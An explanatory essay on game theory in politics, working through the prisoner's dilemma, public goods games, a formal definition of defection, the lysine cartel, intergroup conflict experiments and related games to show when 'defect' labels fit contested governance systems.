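# When cooperate-versus-defect labels fit large, contested governance systems

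## The prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the two labels

The prisoner's dilemma is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Each player has two moves, which game theorists call "cooperate" and "defect". Each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all of them do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. *Seventy-five years later, the prisoner's dilemma narrative continues to impart new wisdom* (2026), an article for physicists, ranks the model among the most important in the social sciences.

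The vocabulary of the prisoner's dilemma has also spread into talk about politics. A country that breaks a treaty "defects", as does a firm that dodges a regulation or a taxpayer who hides income, while those who comply "cooperate". The words are convenient and often apt. But using them assumes that everyone in the system would rather live with full compliance than with none, and in many political systems that is what people are arguing about. A little arithmetic shows where this assumption enters.

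### Two players

The standard story, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) has it, goes roughly like this. Police arrest two people for a bank robbery and put them in separate cells. The prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on a firearms charge. "Cooperate" here means cooperating with the other suspect, by staying silent, and "defect" means confessing. (It is easy to get this backwards, since the suspect who confesses is the one helping the police.)

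Numbers can stand in for the sentences, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In each cell the first player's payoff comes first.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional letters. A player who defects alone gets T (for "temptation"), here 3. Each player gets R ("reward"), here 2, if both cooperate, and P ("punishment"), here 1, if both defect. A player who cooperates alone gets S ("sucker"), here 0. The game is a prisoner's dilemma for any numbers where T > R > P > S.

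If the second player cooperates, the first player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists say that it *dominates* cooperating. The same is true for the second player, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Each player can work out that defecting is better without guessing what the other will do, or even knowing what the other wants.

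The cell where both defect is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. If one player switches to cooperating, their payoff drops from 1 to 0. In every other cell, a player can gain by switching to defection. If both cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 2 to 3, and if only one cooperates, that player can raise theirs from 0 to 1.

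A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. The only one in the table is the move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, which gives each player an extra point. If the first player is instead defecting alone and collecting 3, that player loses a point by moving to mutual cooperation. So the claim that everyone gains from cooperation holds only for a move from universal defection to universal cooperation, and it can be false for a move from the current situation.

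In T > R > P > S, the inequalities T > R and P > S make defection dominant, while R > P makes mutual defection worse for both players than mutual cooperation. If the values of R and P are swapped, so that each player gets 2 from mutual defection and 1 from mutual cooperation, defection still dominates, but it now leaves both players better off than mutual cooperation would. Someone watching only the moves would see two people defecting in both games, because the games differ only in how the players rank the outcomes.

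The payoffs in the table stand for whatever the players care about, selfish or not, so two charities with different missions can face a prisoner's dilemma. Every inequality compares two payoffs of the same player, so we don't have to decide whether a point for one player is worth as much as a point for the other. That question becomes hard to avoid once some people gain and others lose.

### Many players

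Political systems have more than two members, and the simplest way to extend the game to larger groups works badly. It gives every cooperator the payoff S and every defector T whenever a group contains both, however many there are of each. A cooperator would then be as badly off with one defector in the group as with a hundred, and probably few real situations are like that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

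The *public goods game* does better. It is a game in which each member decides how much to pay towards something whose effects reach every member, such as clean air or national defence. Its usual form is linear. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, give each of n members the same endowment of y tokens. Member i contributes g_i of them, somewhere between none and all, and keeps the rest. The payoff is then

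payoff of member i = y − g_i + a × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n)

A member's payoff is what they started with, minus what they put in, plus *a* times what everyone put in. The number *a* is the *marginal return*, which is what one member gains from each token that anyone contributes.

Two conditions turn this into a many-player prisoner's dilemma.

- **a < 1.** A token kept is worth 1 to its owner, and a token contributed brings that owner back only a. Contributing therefore loses 1 − a per token, whatever the others do, and giving nothing is the dominant choice.
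- **na > 1.** The same token brings a to each of the n members, so the group as a whole gets na for it. If everybody contributes everything, each member ends up with na × y instead of y, which is more whenever na is above 1.

In this example, five members have 20 tokens each and a = 0.6, so na = 3. Each member gives all 20 tokens or none, which keeps the table small.

| Others who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping the tokens |
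|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 20 |
| 1 | 24 | 32 |
| 2 | 36 | 44 |
| 3 | 48 | 56 |
| 4 | 60 | 68 |

If all five contribute, the pot holds 100 tokens and each member gets 60. If none does, each keeps 20. A lone contributor gives up 20, gets back 0.6 × 20 and finishes with 12, while the other four enjoy 32. A lone defector among four contributors does best of all, with 68. The old letters fit: T = 68, R = 60, P = 20 and S = 12. Keeping the tokens is worth 8 more than contributing them in every row, so the temptation is just as strong in a generous group as in a stingy one. (That comes from the straight-line formula. In other versions of the game the gap changes as more people contribute.)

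The dilemma disappears if either condition fails. With a = 1.2, contributors get back more than they put in, so holding back is a mistake. With a = 0.15, the group gets only 0.75 for each token, and if all five contribute everything, each ends up with 15 instead of 20. The project wastes money, so all five would vote against it, and a member who refuses to pay is doing what the whole group would want everyone to do. One could still call that member a defector, since the game offers the same two moves, but the reproach would be absurd.

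In this example, na > 1 means both that contributions raise the group's total and that every member gains if all contribute. These two results coincide only because all five members have the same endowment, contribute the same amount and get the same return a. If returns differ between members, or are negative for some, the total can rise while some members lose.

Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, describes a simple version of the public goods game in which four students get $5 each and put as much as they like into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and splits it equally among them, so each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the giver and $1.50 to the other three together. Theory predicts total contributions of zero if players care only about their own money and the full $20 if they are thoroughly public-spirited, but groups typically give $8 to $12. Contributions fall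 when the game is repeated. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, with groups of four and a = 0.4, between 53 and 75 per cent of subjects gave nothing in the last of ten rounds when they had no way to punish one another.

So the model describes an incentive people face, but it is a poor predictor of what each of them will do. An experimenter also controls the money much more than what people want. The generous students may care about fairness or about the other three players, in which case the dollars do not measure their payoffs and they may not be playing a prisoner's dilemma.

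### How the labels reached politics

The first experiment with the game used neither label. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) recounts how Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two people play it a hundred times in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked on military strategy. One player picked row 1 or 2, the other picked column 1 or 2, and they communicated nothing else. The payoffs were in pennies and were unequal. Steady defection, the equilibrium, would have earned the row player nothing and the column player 50 cents, while steady cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. The pair whose play Flood reported in detail made 40 cents and 65 cents, more than they would have earned at the equilibrium but less than under full cooperation.

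Flood and Dresher took this as evidence that people don't necessarily settle on a Nash equilibrium. In *Some Experimental Games* (1958), Flood proposed a "split-the-difference principle" to supplement the theory. John Nash objected that a hundred rounds between the same two people amount to one long game, in which each can react to what the other has done. His objection was reasonable, and much of the later work on cooperation developed from it.

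A few months later, the mathematician Albert Tucker made up the story of the prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005) dates his handout, "A Two-Person Dilemma", to May 1950. Many accounts also credit Tucker with the name "prisoner's dilemma", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its earliest known use in print is in a 1957 book by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

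Several works then brought the idea into the study of politics. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest will often fail to act on it because each hopes that others will contribute instead. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin published "The Tragedy of the Commons" in *Science*. His famous example is an open pasture shared by herdsmen. Each gets the whole benefit of adding another cow but suffers only a share of the damage, so each keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod reported a tournament in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma against one another over many rounds. The winner, "tit for tat", cooperated first and then copied the other player's last move. The book gave a wide readership the hopeful idea that selfish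 players who keep meeting can learn to cooperate.

The labels already fit poorly in Hardin's pasture example. In the simplest version, each herdsman owns one cow and cooperates by keeping it off the grass, so if everyone cooperates, the pasture is empty. The herdsmen may well prefer an empty pasture to a ruined one, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is hardly ideal, and their combined payoff is highest when some of them graze their cows. A rule that punished every "defector" could therefore reduce grazing below the level that is best for the group.

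Meanwhile the words took on moral connotations. Fehr and Gächter kept their instructions neutral, calling the public good a "project" and punishment "assigning points". Outside the laboratory, they note, people use harsher language, such as "scab" for a worker who breaks a strike. "Defect" is less neutral than the first two terms but milder than "scab". It names a row in the model's table, but in ordinary English it suggests a soldier going over to the enemy. A politician who accuses a rival of defecting therefore gets the authority of a technical term while also implying betrayal.

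### What the labels assume

The assumption is that R > P for every member. Even a member who defects in a true prisoner's dilemma would rather have everyone comply than no one. That is why the others can fairly say that the defector is letting down a common cause, and why enforcement can be in the defector's own interest. In the five-member example, a rule forcing everyone to contribute would raise each member's payoff from 20 to 60.

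The experimenter builds this into a laboratory game, at least for monetary payoffs. It surely often holds for tax codes and treaties too, but nobody designs them to guarantee it, so someone has to check. Checking is harder in systems that are both large and contested.

Here, a governance system is *large* when it has many unequal actors with factions of their own. The five members in the example have identical endowments and no internal factions. A tax system covers both nurses and multinational companies. The parties to a treaty are states, and each state contains ministries, industries, regions and rival political parties that want different things from the treaty. "The country defected" is shorthand for the result of an internal dispute. If the government that signed the treaty ranks the payoffs T > R > P > S but the opposition does not, an election can change the game even when no other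 country does anything.

A system is *contested* when its participants disagree about whether full compliance would leave them better off, or about what compliance consists of. Even a small system can be contested. For example, three of four flatmates may want to split the cost of a hot tub, while the fourth would rather not have one in the garden. When the fourth refuses to pay, the others may see this as defection. But the fourth prefers no hot tub to a hot tub with equal shares, so for that flatmate P is greater than R. The three lack an agreement that there should be a shared project, rather than a contribution to one.

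## Deciding who is in the group, what the baseline is and whose losses count

When three flatmates call the fourth a defector for refusing to help pay for a hot tub, they are presumably comparing the refusal with a world in which all four pay. They are also counting their own gains and losses, perhaps the fourth flatmate's, and probably not those of the neighbours who will hear the tub at night. Anyone who uses the word makes choices like these, usually without stating them. The first check is to state them, because the same act can be a defection under one set of choices and a public service under another.

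### A definition with two conditions

Alex Turner's *What counts as defection?* (2020), a post on the internet forum LessWrong, gives a formal version of the everyday idea that defectors help themselves at the group's expense. It needs two ingredients that a payoff table doesn't supply. One is a *baseline*, the pattern of behaviour against which we judge a move. The other is a set of *welfare weights*, which fix how much each participant's gains and losses count when we add up the effect on the group. (The weights can be zero but not negative, so nobody's suffering counts as a benefit.)

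Suppose that everyone follows the baseline except one player, who does something else. That move is a defection if

- it raises the mover's own payoff, and
- it lowers the weighted total of all the players' payoffs.

If d_j is the change in player j's payoff and w_j is that player's weight, then player i defects when player i gains (d_i > 0) but the weighted sum of all players' changes is negative (w_1 × d_1 + … + w_n × d_n < 0). Turner defines cooperation as the players keeping to a baseline from which someone could have defected.

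In the public goods game with five members and a marginal return of 0.6, if the baseline is that everyone contributes all 20 tokens, a member who keeps them instead gains 8, going from 60 to 68, while each of the other four loses 12. Under equal weights the total falls by 40, so this is a defection, as expected.

Under the two conditions, no move in a *constant-sum* game, where the players divide a fixed amount, is a defection if everyone's gains and losses are weighted equally. Whatever one player gains the others lose, so the total never falls. Political parties that care only about their share of a fixed number of seats are playing such a game. With unequal weights, a move can lower the total. For example, if a pound counts for more when a poor person has it, a richer player who takes it lowers the total.

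At the other extreme are games in which all the players have identical payoffs. A mover who gains there brings everyone else the same gain, so again nobody can defect. Members of a rescue team who want only to find the missing climber can make mistakes or disobey their leader, but they can't defect against one another. (Turner credits Joel Leibo with the remark that these two results formalise the proverb "all's fair in love and war".)

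Under Turner's definition, a Pareto improvement is never a defection, whatever the weights, because nobody loses from it. This holds even when the move breaks a rule or promise, since the breach matters only through the harm it does. A driver who runs a red light on an empty road saves a minute and harms nobody, so the driver has not defected, though there may be good reasons to fine them anyway.

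The most important result for governance is that nobody can defect from a Nash equilibrium, because no player can gain by being the only one to leave it, and so the first condition fails. When none of the five members contributes, each has 20. That is far less than 60, but a member who keeps the tokens has not defected from the existing pattern. Similarly, an official who takes bribes has not defected if everyone in the ministry takes them and an honest official would only lose income.

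To call such people defectors, a critic has to use a different baseline, such as one in which everyone contributes. That can be fair, particularly if they promised to contribute. But the definition compares a move with what happens when everyone else keeps to the baseline, and in a bad equilibrium the others aren't contributing. If one member starts contributing alone, their payoff drops from 20 to 12. The critic may have an excellent case for everyone moving to full contribution together, but a member who declines to go first has not broken an arrangement that the others were keeping.

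The definition gives an awkward result when the baseline is one member contributing and the other four not. If the lone contributor stops, that member gains 8 and the others lose 12 each, so the definition counts stopping as defection against four people who never contributed. Hardly anyone would call it that. An accusation of defection normally implies that the accusers are keeping to the baseline themselves, but Turner's two conditions don't require this. They identify moves that do net harm, without settling who is to blame.

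Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the move marked "defect" isn't always a defection in this sense. If the temptation payoff in the two-player table rises from 3 to 5 and the others stay at 2, 1 and 0, the ordering T > R > P > S still holds. But a player who abandons mutual cooperation now gains 3 while the other loses 2, so the total rises from 4 to 5, and under equal weights this isn't a defection. Turner proves that every symmetric two-player prisoner's dilemma has some opportunity for defection. When T + S is at least as large as 2R, however, that opportunity exists only when the other player has already stopped cooperating, or might have.

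### Whose losses count

Suppose a move gives A 3 points and costs B and C 2 points each. A clearly gains, so everything turns on the total.

| Weights of A, B and C | Weighted total | Is it a defection? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 | Yes |
| 2, 1, 1 | 6 − 2 − 2 = +2 | No |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3 − 2 = +1 | No |

In the last row, C has a weight of zero, which has the same effect as leaving C out of the group. Deciding who is in the group is therefore one way of choosing weights, and perhaps the least visible one.

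With B and C weighted at 1, the label disappears once A's weight reaches 4/3. Many people would accept a weight well above that if A is a subsistence farmer who diverts water from two golf courses, but few would if A owns a golf course and B and C are the farmers. Any move that benefits the mover and hurts someone else can raise or lower the weighted total, depending on how heavily we count each person. A move that benefits the mover gets the same verdict under all positive weights only if it hurts nobody.

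So someone has to set the weights before the definition can yield a verdict. Turner suggests that they might represent a perceived social agreement or come out of explicit bargaining, but doesn't go into more detail. In a contested system, the parties will tend to favour weights that clear them of defecting, and bargaining over the weights can become a dispute of its own. An analyst can publish the weights and work out how far they have to move before the verdict changes. The accusation is fragile if the verdict changes when A counts for 4/3 as much as B, and fairly safe if A would have to count for fifty times as much.

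Adding A's 3 to B's −2 also assumes that a point means the same to both of them, which ordinary game theory does not assume. Doubling all of A's payoffs leaves A's choices, the dominant moves and the Nash equilibria unchanged, but it turns A's 3 into a 6 and the total from −1 into +2, just as doubling A's weight did. So even someone who could predict everything A, B and C will do might not know whether A's move is a defection.

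Measuring gains and losses in money puts them in the same unit. Turner notes that, under equal weights, the second condition amounts to requiring that the move is not a *Kaldor-Hicks improvement*, a change whose winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. If all the gains and losses are in pounds, an economist can check this. But losing £100 hurts a nurse more than a multinational company, so an analyst who counts pounds equally gives the nurse's hardship less weight. Some losses, such as losing a say in how one's town is run, have no agreed price.

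### Sellers and buyers

Turner gives the example of a spy who leaks secrets, which benefits the spy and Russia but is a defection against America. If Russians counted too, whether the leak was still a defection would depend on the secrets.

Cartels raise the same problem in a form that courts have examined in detail. A cartel's members are rival sellers who agree to keep prices up or output down. For them, the high price is a public good. Each gives up some sales to support it and all of them benefit, but each would do better still by quietly undercutting the rest. The practice continues. The Brussels Times' *EU slaps €471.9m fine on largest fragrance firms* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission fined three fragrance makers for sharing price information about their dealings with Unilever.

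The lysine cartel of the 1990s left an unusually full record because one of its executives was secretly taping the others for the FBI. Lysine is an amino acid that manufacturers add to animal feed to speed up growth. In *United States v. Andreas*, the appeal judge Kanne (2000) describes how a price war had pushed the price of lysine down to about 70 cents a pound when producers from the United States and Japan met in Mexico City in June 1992. Two months later the cartel raised the price to $1.05. But the producers hadn't agreed how much each could sell, so each had a reason to undercut the others, and in 1993 the price fell. That autumn most of them accepted sales quotas, and any firm that sold more than its quota was to buy lysine from those that had sold less than theirs. One Japanese executive testified that "lowering the price is very silly" when a firm's sales are guaranteed.

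The prosecutor Hammond (2001), in *The Fly On The Wall Has Been Bugged*, describes how each firm in the lysine cartel reported its monthly sales to an "auditor" at one of the others, who sent round a scoresheet. Hammond also reports that an American executive threatened to retaliate if the other firms rejected the quotas. Monitoring and threats like these could appear in a textbook account of how a group sustains cooperation.

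The buyers were outside the group. Archer Daniels Midland, the American member, had an internal slogan: "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy." According to Kanne, one of its executives worried that customers might "cheat" the producers by bargaining the price down, apparently with claims of lower offers from rivals. The customers had never agreed to pay the cartel's price. Hammond does count the farmers at the end of the chain, and calls price fixing theft.

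Suppose one of five lysine producers undercuts the rest and gains 4, each of the other four loses 3, and the buyers together gain 10. The buyers can gain more than the producers lose overall because the lower price lets them buy lysine they would otherwise have gone without. Undercutting is a defection if only producers count, because the total falls by 8, but not if buyers count equally, because the total then rises by 2.

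The label also depends on the baseline. If we start from competitive prices and treat the five producers as a single player, forming the cartel counts as defection. The same figures then apply in reverse, so the producers gain 8 and the buyers lose 10.

Governments side with the buyers, so they try to make cartel members defect, mainly by offering leniency to firms that confess. The U.S. Department of Justice describes how such programmes induce firms to "race to the government" with evidence against the others. A 2023 submission to the OECD uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain the idea and calls for "mounting pressure towards defection within a cartel".

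### Two groups that harm each other

A cartel harms its customers, who mostly can't harm it back. Many political conflicts are more symmetrical, with each side's effort helping its own members and hurting the other side. The psychologist Gary Bornstein built a game for this case, the *intergroup prisoner's dilemma*. *Intergroup Conflict* (Bornstein, 2002) uses this and other "team games" to study how the rational choices for an individual, for that individual's group and for everyone together can conflict.

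A small change to the public goods formula produces an example. There are two groups of three, and each member has 20 tokens. A token that a member contributes brings 0.5 to each of the three people in that member's own group and takes 0.5 from each of the three in the other. If everyone in a group does the same thing, each member of the first group gets these payoffs:

| | Second group keeps its tokens | Second group contributes |
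|---|---|---|
| **First group contributes** | 30 | 0 |
| **First group keeps its tokens** | 20 | −10 |

Each group does better by contributing, whatever the other group does. But if both contribute, all six people end up with nothing, when they could have kept their 20 tokens each. Between the groups, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping the tokens is the cooperative move.

Each group's members face another prisoner's dilemma among themselves, in which keeping the tokens is the uncooperative move. A member who stops contributing gains 10, leaves each of the two teammates 10 worse off and spares each of the three opponents a loss of 10. Under equal weights, this is a defection against the team, whose total falls by 10, but not against all six players, whose total rises by 20.

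Goren and Bornstein (2000), in *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, quote an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Each soldier in a large battle is safer taking no chances, but if none of them takes any, the result is a rout. If the soldiers on the other side also hung back, there would be no battle rather than a rout.

Goren and Bornstein had 120 students play a game of this kind for 60 rounds, in teams of three, with instructions that never mentioned cooperation or defection. In half of the sessions, teammates could talk to one another before each round, but not to the other team, and in the other half nobody could talk. The silent players contributed 25 per cent of the time on average and the talking players 63 per cent. But in four of the ten talking sessions, both teams eventually stopped contributing altogether. In three they approached full contribution,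 the most destructive outcome, and in the other three they stayed in between. The higher average therefore doesn't show that talking consistently makes people more cooperative towards their team and more hostile to outsiders.

Contributions also fell in the silent sessions, but probably for a different reason. Goren and Bornstein attribute that decline to individuals each learning that they did better by not contributing. The teams that talked and stopped contributing had to agree to stop and trust the other side to do the same. Someone who saw only the number of contributions could mistake a truce between two teams for apathy among their members.

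### Adding a way to help without harming

The basic game is flawed as evidence about motives because members can't help their own group without hurting the other. In 2008 Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv added a way to help without harming. Each player could keep the money, put it into a pool that helped their own group and harmed the other, or put it into a pool that helped their own group without affecting the other.

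In the numerical example above, such a pool would let all six people end up with 30. If everyone is paying into the harmless pool and one member stops, that member gains 10, the two teammates lose 10 each and the opponents lose nothing. The total falls by 10 whether we count three people or six, so free riding is labelled defection on either count and can no longer be defended as peacemaking.

Players overwhelmingly used the harmless pool when it was available. *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) reports that contributions to the harmful pool were about 30 per cent in the basic game and about 6 per cent once the harmless pool was added, while total contributions rose. *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups* (Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar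 pattern in a game that also let people benefit both groups at once.

Still, groups that an experimenter has just made up have no reason to dislike each other. Weisel and Böhm therefore ran the games online with real rivals. In their first study, 395 fans of four German football clubs each decided what to do with €40, on behalf of a group of three fans that faced three fans of the same or another club. In the basic game 58 per cent contributed. When there was a harmless pool too, 56 per cent chose it and 23 per cent chose the harmful one. So a real rivalry leaves more hostility than the laboratory did, but much of what looks like aggression in the basic game still seems to be loyalty with no other outlet. (The choices were rather cheap, since only six of the fans, drawn at random, received the money.)

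The results were less encouraging in a second version of the game, where one pool helped only the player's own group and the other helped both groups at no extra cost to the player. Overall, 35 per cent chose to help only their own group, and 60 per cent did so among fans facing their club's arch-rivals. The second study involved 1,550 students who supported German political parties. Among those who faced supporters of the far-right NPD and contributed anything, 85 per cent declined to help the other group.

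Turner's definition doesn't cover this behaviour. The players who refused free help, or chose the harmful pool over the harmless one, gained nothing by it, so they don't meet the first condition for defecting. If the other group counts at all, they were hardly cooperating with it either. Someone who treats every harmful act in politics as a defection will miss the cases where people simply want the other side to do worse.

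### Local and wider public goods

Groups also sit inside larger groups, as towns do in countries, and contributing to one may mean withholding from the other. Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani (2026), in *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, tested what happens when people can choose which level to contribute to. They put players into 171 groups of six, each called "Allshire", and split each group into two local halves of three. In each of 20 rounds, every player had one coin to keep or invest. If at least four of the six invested in Allshire, all six received 2 coins each. In some groups, players could instead invest the coin locally, and if at least two of the three in a half did so, all three received 2 coins each.

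With only the Allshire fund available, players invested in it 68.1 per cent of the time. When they could also invest locally, that fell to 44.7 per cent, and they chose local investment 26.9 per cent of the time. The share who kept their coin fell slightly, from 31.9 to 28.4 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers raised the Allshire payoff from 2 coins to 2.5, investment in it rose to 60.7 per cent, with most of the increase coming from the local funds.

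At the original payoffs, two successful local funds need four investors and pay 2 coins to all six players, exactly as a successful Allshire fund does. Switching to local funds therefore did no harm in itself, though an enthusiast for Allshire might call it defection. Because players switched without coordinating, they earned slightly less on average than the groups with no local option (32.4 coins against 34.6), even though the extra fund increased the maximum that six well-organised players could have earned. The stakes were tiny, the groups were small and all the participants were Western, so the percentages won't carry over to real towns and countries. Pilgrim and colleagues expect only the direction of the effect to carry over.

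They also use "defect" for keeping the coin, as most experimenters would, and here the baseline matters again. In a single round with only the Allshire fund, if five others are investing, the sixth player can keep the coin and gain 1 without anyone losing, which is a Pareto improvement. If exactly three others are investing, a player who keeps the coin makes the fund fail and ends up worse off. Neither choice is a defection in Turner's sense. The label fits only when players are unsure what the others will do. If q is the probability that exactly three others invest, keeping the coin changes the player's own expected payoff by 1 − 2q and the group's total by 1 − 12q. It is a defection when q lies between 1/12 and 1/2. Below that range, keeping the coin raises the group's expected total, and above it, a selfish player would invest anyway.

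## Checking that the participants' preferences form a prisoner's dilemma

In the Allshire game the experimenters set the payoffs, but people who call a government a defector for breaking a treaty are usually guessing what it wants. The second check is to find out from the participants themselves. Three questions go a long way:

1. Would you comply if the others did?
2. Would you comply if they didn't?
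3. Is everyone complying better for you than no one complying?

The first question compares R with T, the second compares S with P, and the third compares R with P. Someone who answers no, no and yes has T > R, P > S and R > P, which gives the prisoner's dilemma ranking, T > R > P > S, while any other combination of answers gives a different game.

| Comply if the others do? | Comply if they don't? | All complying better than none? | Game |
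|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Yes | No | Yes | Stag hunt |
| No | Yes | Yes | Chicken |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Harmony |
| No | No | No | Deadlock |

The table leaves out three combinations of answers. One of them, yes, yes and no, describes a prisoner's dilemma with the "cooperate" and "defect" labels swapped. The two groups of three discussed earlier, which harmed each other by contributing, would give these answers.

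### Five versions of one public good

The public goods game with five members can produce all five games in the table. Each member still has 20 tokens and contributes or keeps them. Only how contributions translate into benefits changes from game to game. The tables below give one member's payoff when the other four all contribute and when none of them does.

With a marginal return of 0.6, the game is the familiar prisoner's dilemma.

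| Prisoner's dilemma | Other four contribute | Other four keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Member contributes** | 60 | 12 |
| **Member keeps** | 68 | 20 |

The problem here is temptation, so the remedy is to make defecting less rewarding or cooperating more so. Fining members more than 8 tokens for keeping theirs is enough. If nobody has the authority to collect fines, the members may be able to punish one another. Suppose each contributor can destroy 3 tokens belonging to anyone who doesn't contribute. A lone defector then loses 12 tokens and ends up with 56, which is less than 60. But if nobody else contributes, there is nobody to punish a member for defecting, and a lone contributor still gets 12 tokens instead of 20. Members now do best by contributing when everyone else does and by keeping their tokens when nobody else contributes, so the game is a *stag hunt*.

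The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each could catch a rabbit alone. A public good works the same way if it needs everyone's contribution. Suppose the project pays each member 60 if all five contribute, and otherwise fails and contributors lose what they put in.

| Stag hunt | Other four contribute | Other four keep |
|---|---|---|
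| **Member contributes** | 60 | 0 |
| **Member keeps** | 20 | 20 |

No one is tempted to exploit the others, but contributing is risky. It has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all four others will contribute is above one in three. If the four decide independently, each has to be about 76 per cent likely to contribute. With nineteen others and the same payoffs, the figure is about 94 per cent, so a large group can fail even when all its members want the same thing. The remedy is assurance, for example a pledge that binds each member only once everyone has signed.

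In *chicken*, someone has to give way, but each player wants someone else to do it. The game is named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Suppose the good costs 20 tokens in total and is worth 30 to each member, and the contributors split the cost.

| Chicken | Other four contribute | Other four keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Member contributes** | 46 | 30 |
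| **Member keeps** | 50 | 20 |

A member who expects the others to pay will keep the tokens, but would rather pay the whole bill than go without. The danger is that all five wait for someone else to pay, or that the same person always pays. A rota or a rule charging each member 4 tokens would help.

*Harmony* is what happens when the marginal return is 1.2.

| Harmony | Other four contribute | Other four keep |
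|---|---|---|
| **Member contributes** | 120 | 24 |
| **Member keeps** | 116 | 20 |

Contributing is better in both columns, so people who still don't contribute have probably misunderstood the benefits or can't raise the money. They need information or a loan, and a fine would punish them for being confused or poor.

*Deadlock* results from a marginal return of 0.15.

| Deadlock | Other four contribute | Other four keep |
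|---|---|---|
| **Member contributes** | 15 | 3 |
| **Member keeps** | 32 | 20 |

All five keep their tokens, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma. But here keeping them is the right choice, so the remedy is to drop the project or design a better one.

*From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) describes how changes in payoffs turn one of these games into another. Swapping a player's best and second-best outcomes turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and then swapping the two worst turns the stag hunt into harmony, which Bruns calls "Concord". Chicken needs only the first swap to become harmony, so it may be easier to solve.

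In a big group, the first two questions are worth asking at several levels of compliance. A firm might refuse to follow a voluntary code if none of its competitors did, agree once half of them had joined, and be tempted to leave when nearly all of them had.

### When analysts supply the answers

Political theorists have often assumed what participants prefer instead of checking. *Prisoners of Reason* (Amadae, 2015) describes how the prisoner's dilemma spread from nuclear strategy to arms control, market bargaining, voting, pollution and the general argument for having a government. Amadae objects that a narrow view of what people want spread with it.

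Amadae imagines different people in the prisoner's cell. A commando stays silent out of honour. A team member stays silent because the pair does better that way. An "assurance seeker" would gladly stay silent if sure the partner would too, but confesses for fear of spending ten years in prison alone. "Homo strategicus" confesses because that means less time in prison whatever the partner does. According to Amadae, most game theorists endorse only this last way of reasoning.

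A game theorist could reply that payoffs can stand for anything, including honour, so the commando and the assurance seeker are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and the assurance seeker is in a stag hunt. That reply is fair if the game theorist has found out what the prisoners care about, but it doesn't help an analyst who has taken the payoffs from the prison sentences. Amadae also objects that game theory attaches value to outcomes and so leaves no room for promises or fair play, which concern how an outcome comes about. An analyst can partly meet this objection by describing the outcomes more fully. A government may rank "we pay less tax" differently from "we pay less tax after breaking our word".

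In *The Schelling Choice is “Rabbit”, not “Stag”* (2019), Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, describes making a similar mistake in everyday life. Arnold saw problems that everyone could fix with a bit of effort and wondered why people defected so much. Arnold began subtly punishing them, and they seemed to punish Arnold in return.

A version of the stag hunt by another writer, Duncan Sabien, changed Arnold's mind. Five hunters share everything they catch. Hunting stag costs each of them 5 points, and a stag is worth 50, so each gains 5 from a successful hunt. Hunting rabbit costs 1 point and brings in 3, so each gains 2 if they all hunt rabbit. If one hunter goes after a rabbit while the rest hunt stag, the stag escapes through the gap. The other four lose 4.4 points each and the rabbit hunter loses 0.4, so the rabbit hunter would have done better by joining the stag hunt.

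Sabien also gives the hunters different savings, from 15 points for the richest to 5 for the poorest. After a failed stag hunt, the poorest has 0.6 points left, which isn't enough even for a rabbit hunt. So people who face the same payoffs may need very different amounts of assurance, and those who call for boldness may be the ones best able to withstand a failure.

Arnold now assumes that people will hunt rabbit by default, so anyone who wants a stag hunt has to build support first, perhaps by asking for commitments and going ahead only if enough people make them. Arnold still calls it defecting when someone promises to pay the rent on time and doesn't, but uses "rabbit" for several other kinds of refusal. One person nods vaguely at a proposal and does an hour's work when the organiser expected ten. Another would like a new norm but doubts that enough people will adopt it. A third doesn't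 think the project is important.

Only the person who would like the new norm is clearly in a stag hunt. The person who thinks the project is unimportant may answer no to the third question, and reassurance won't change that answer. "Rabbit" is a kinder label than "defect", but it can also obscure whether someone doubts the plan will work or doesn't want it.

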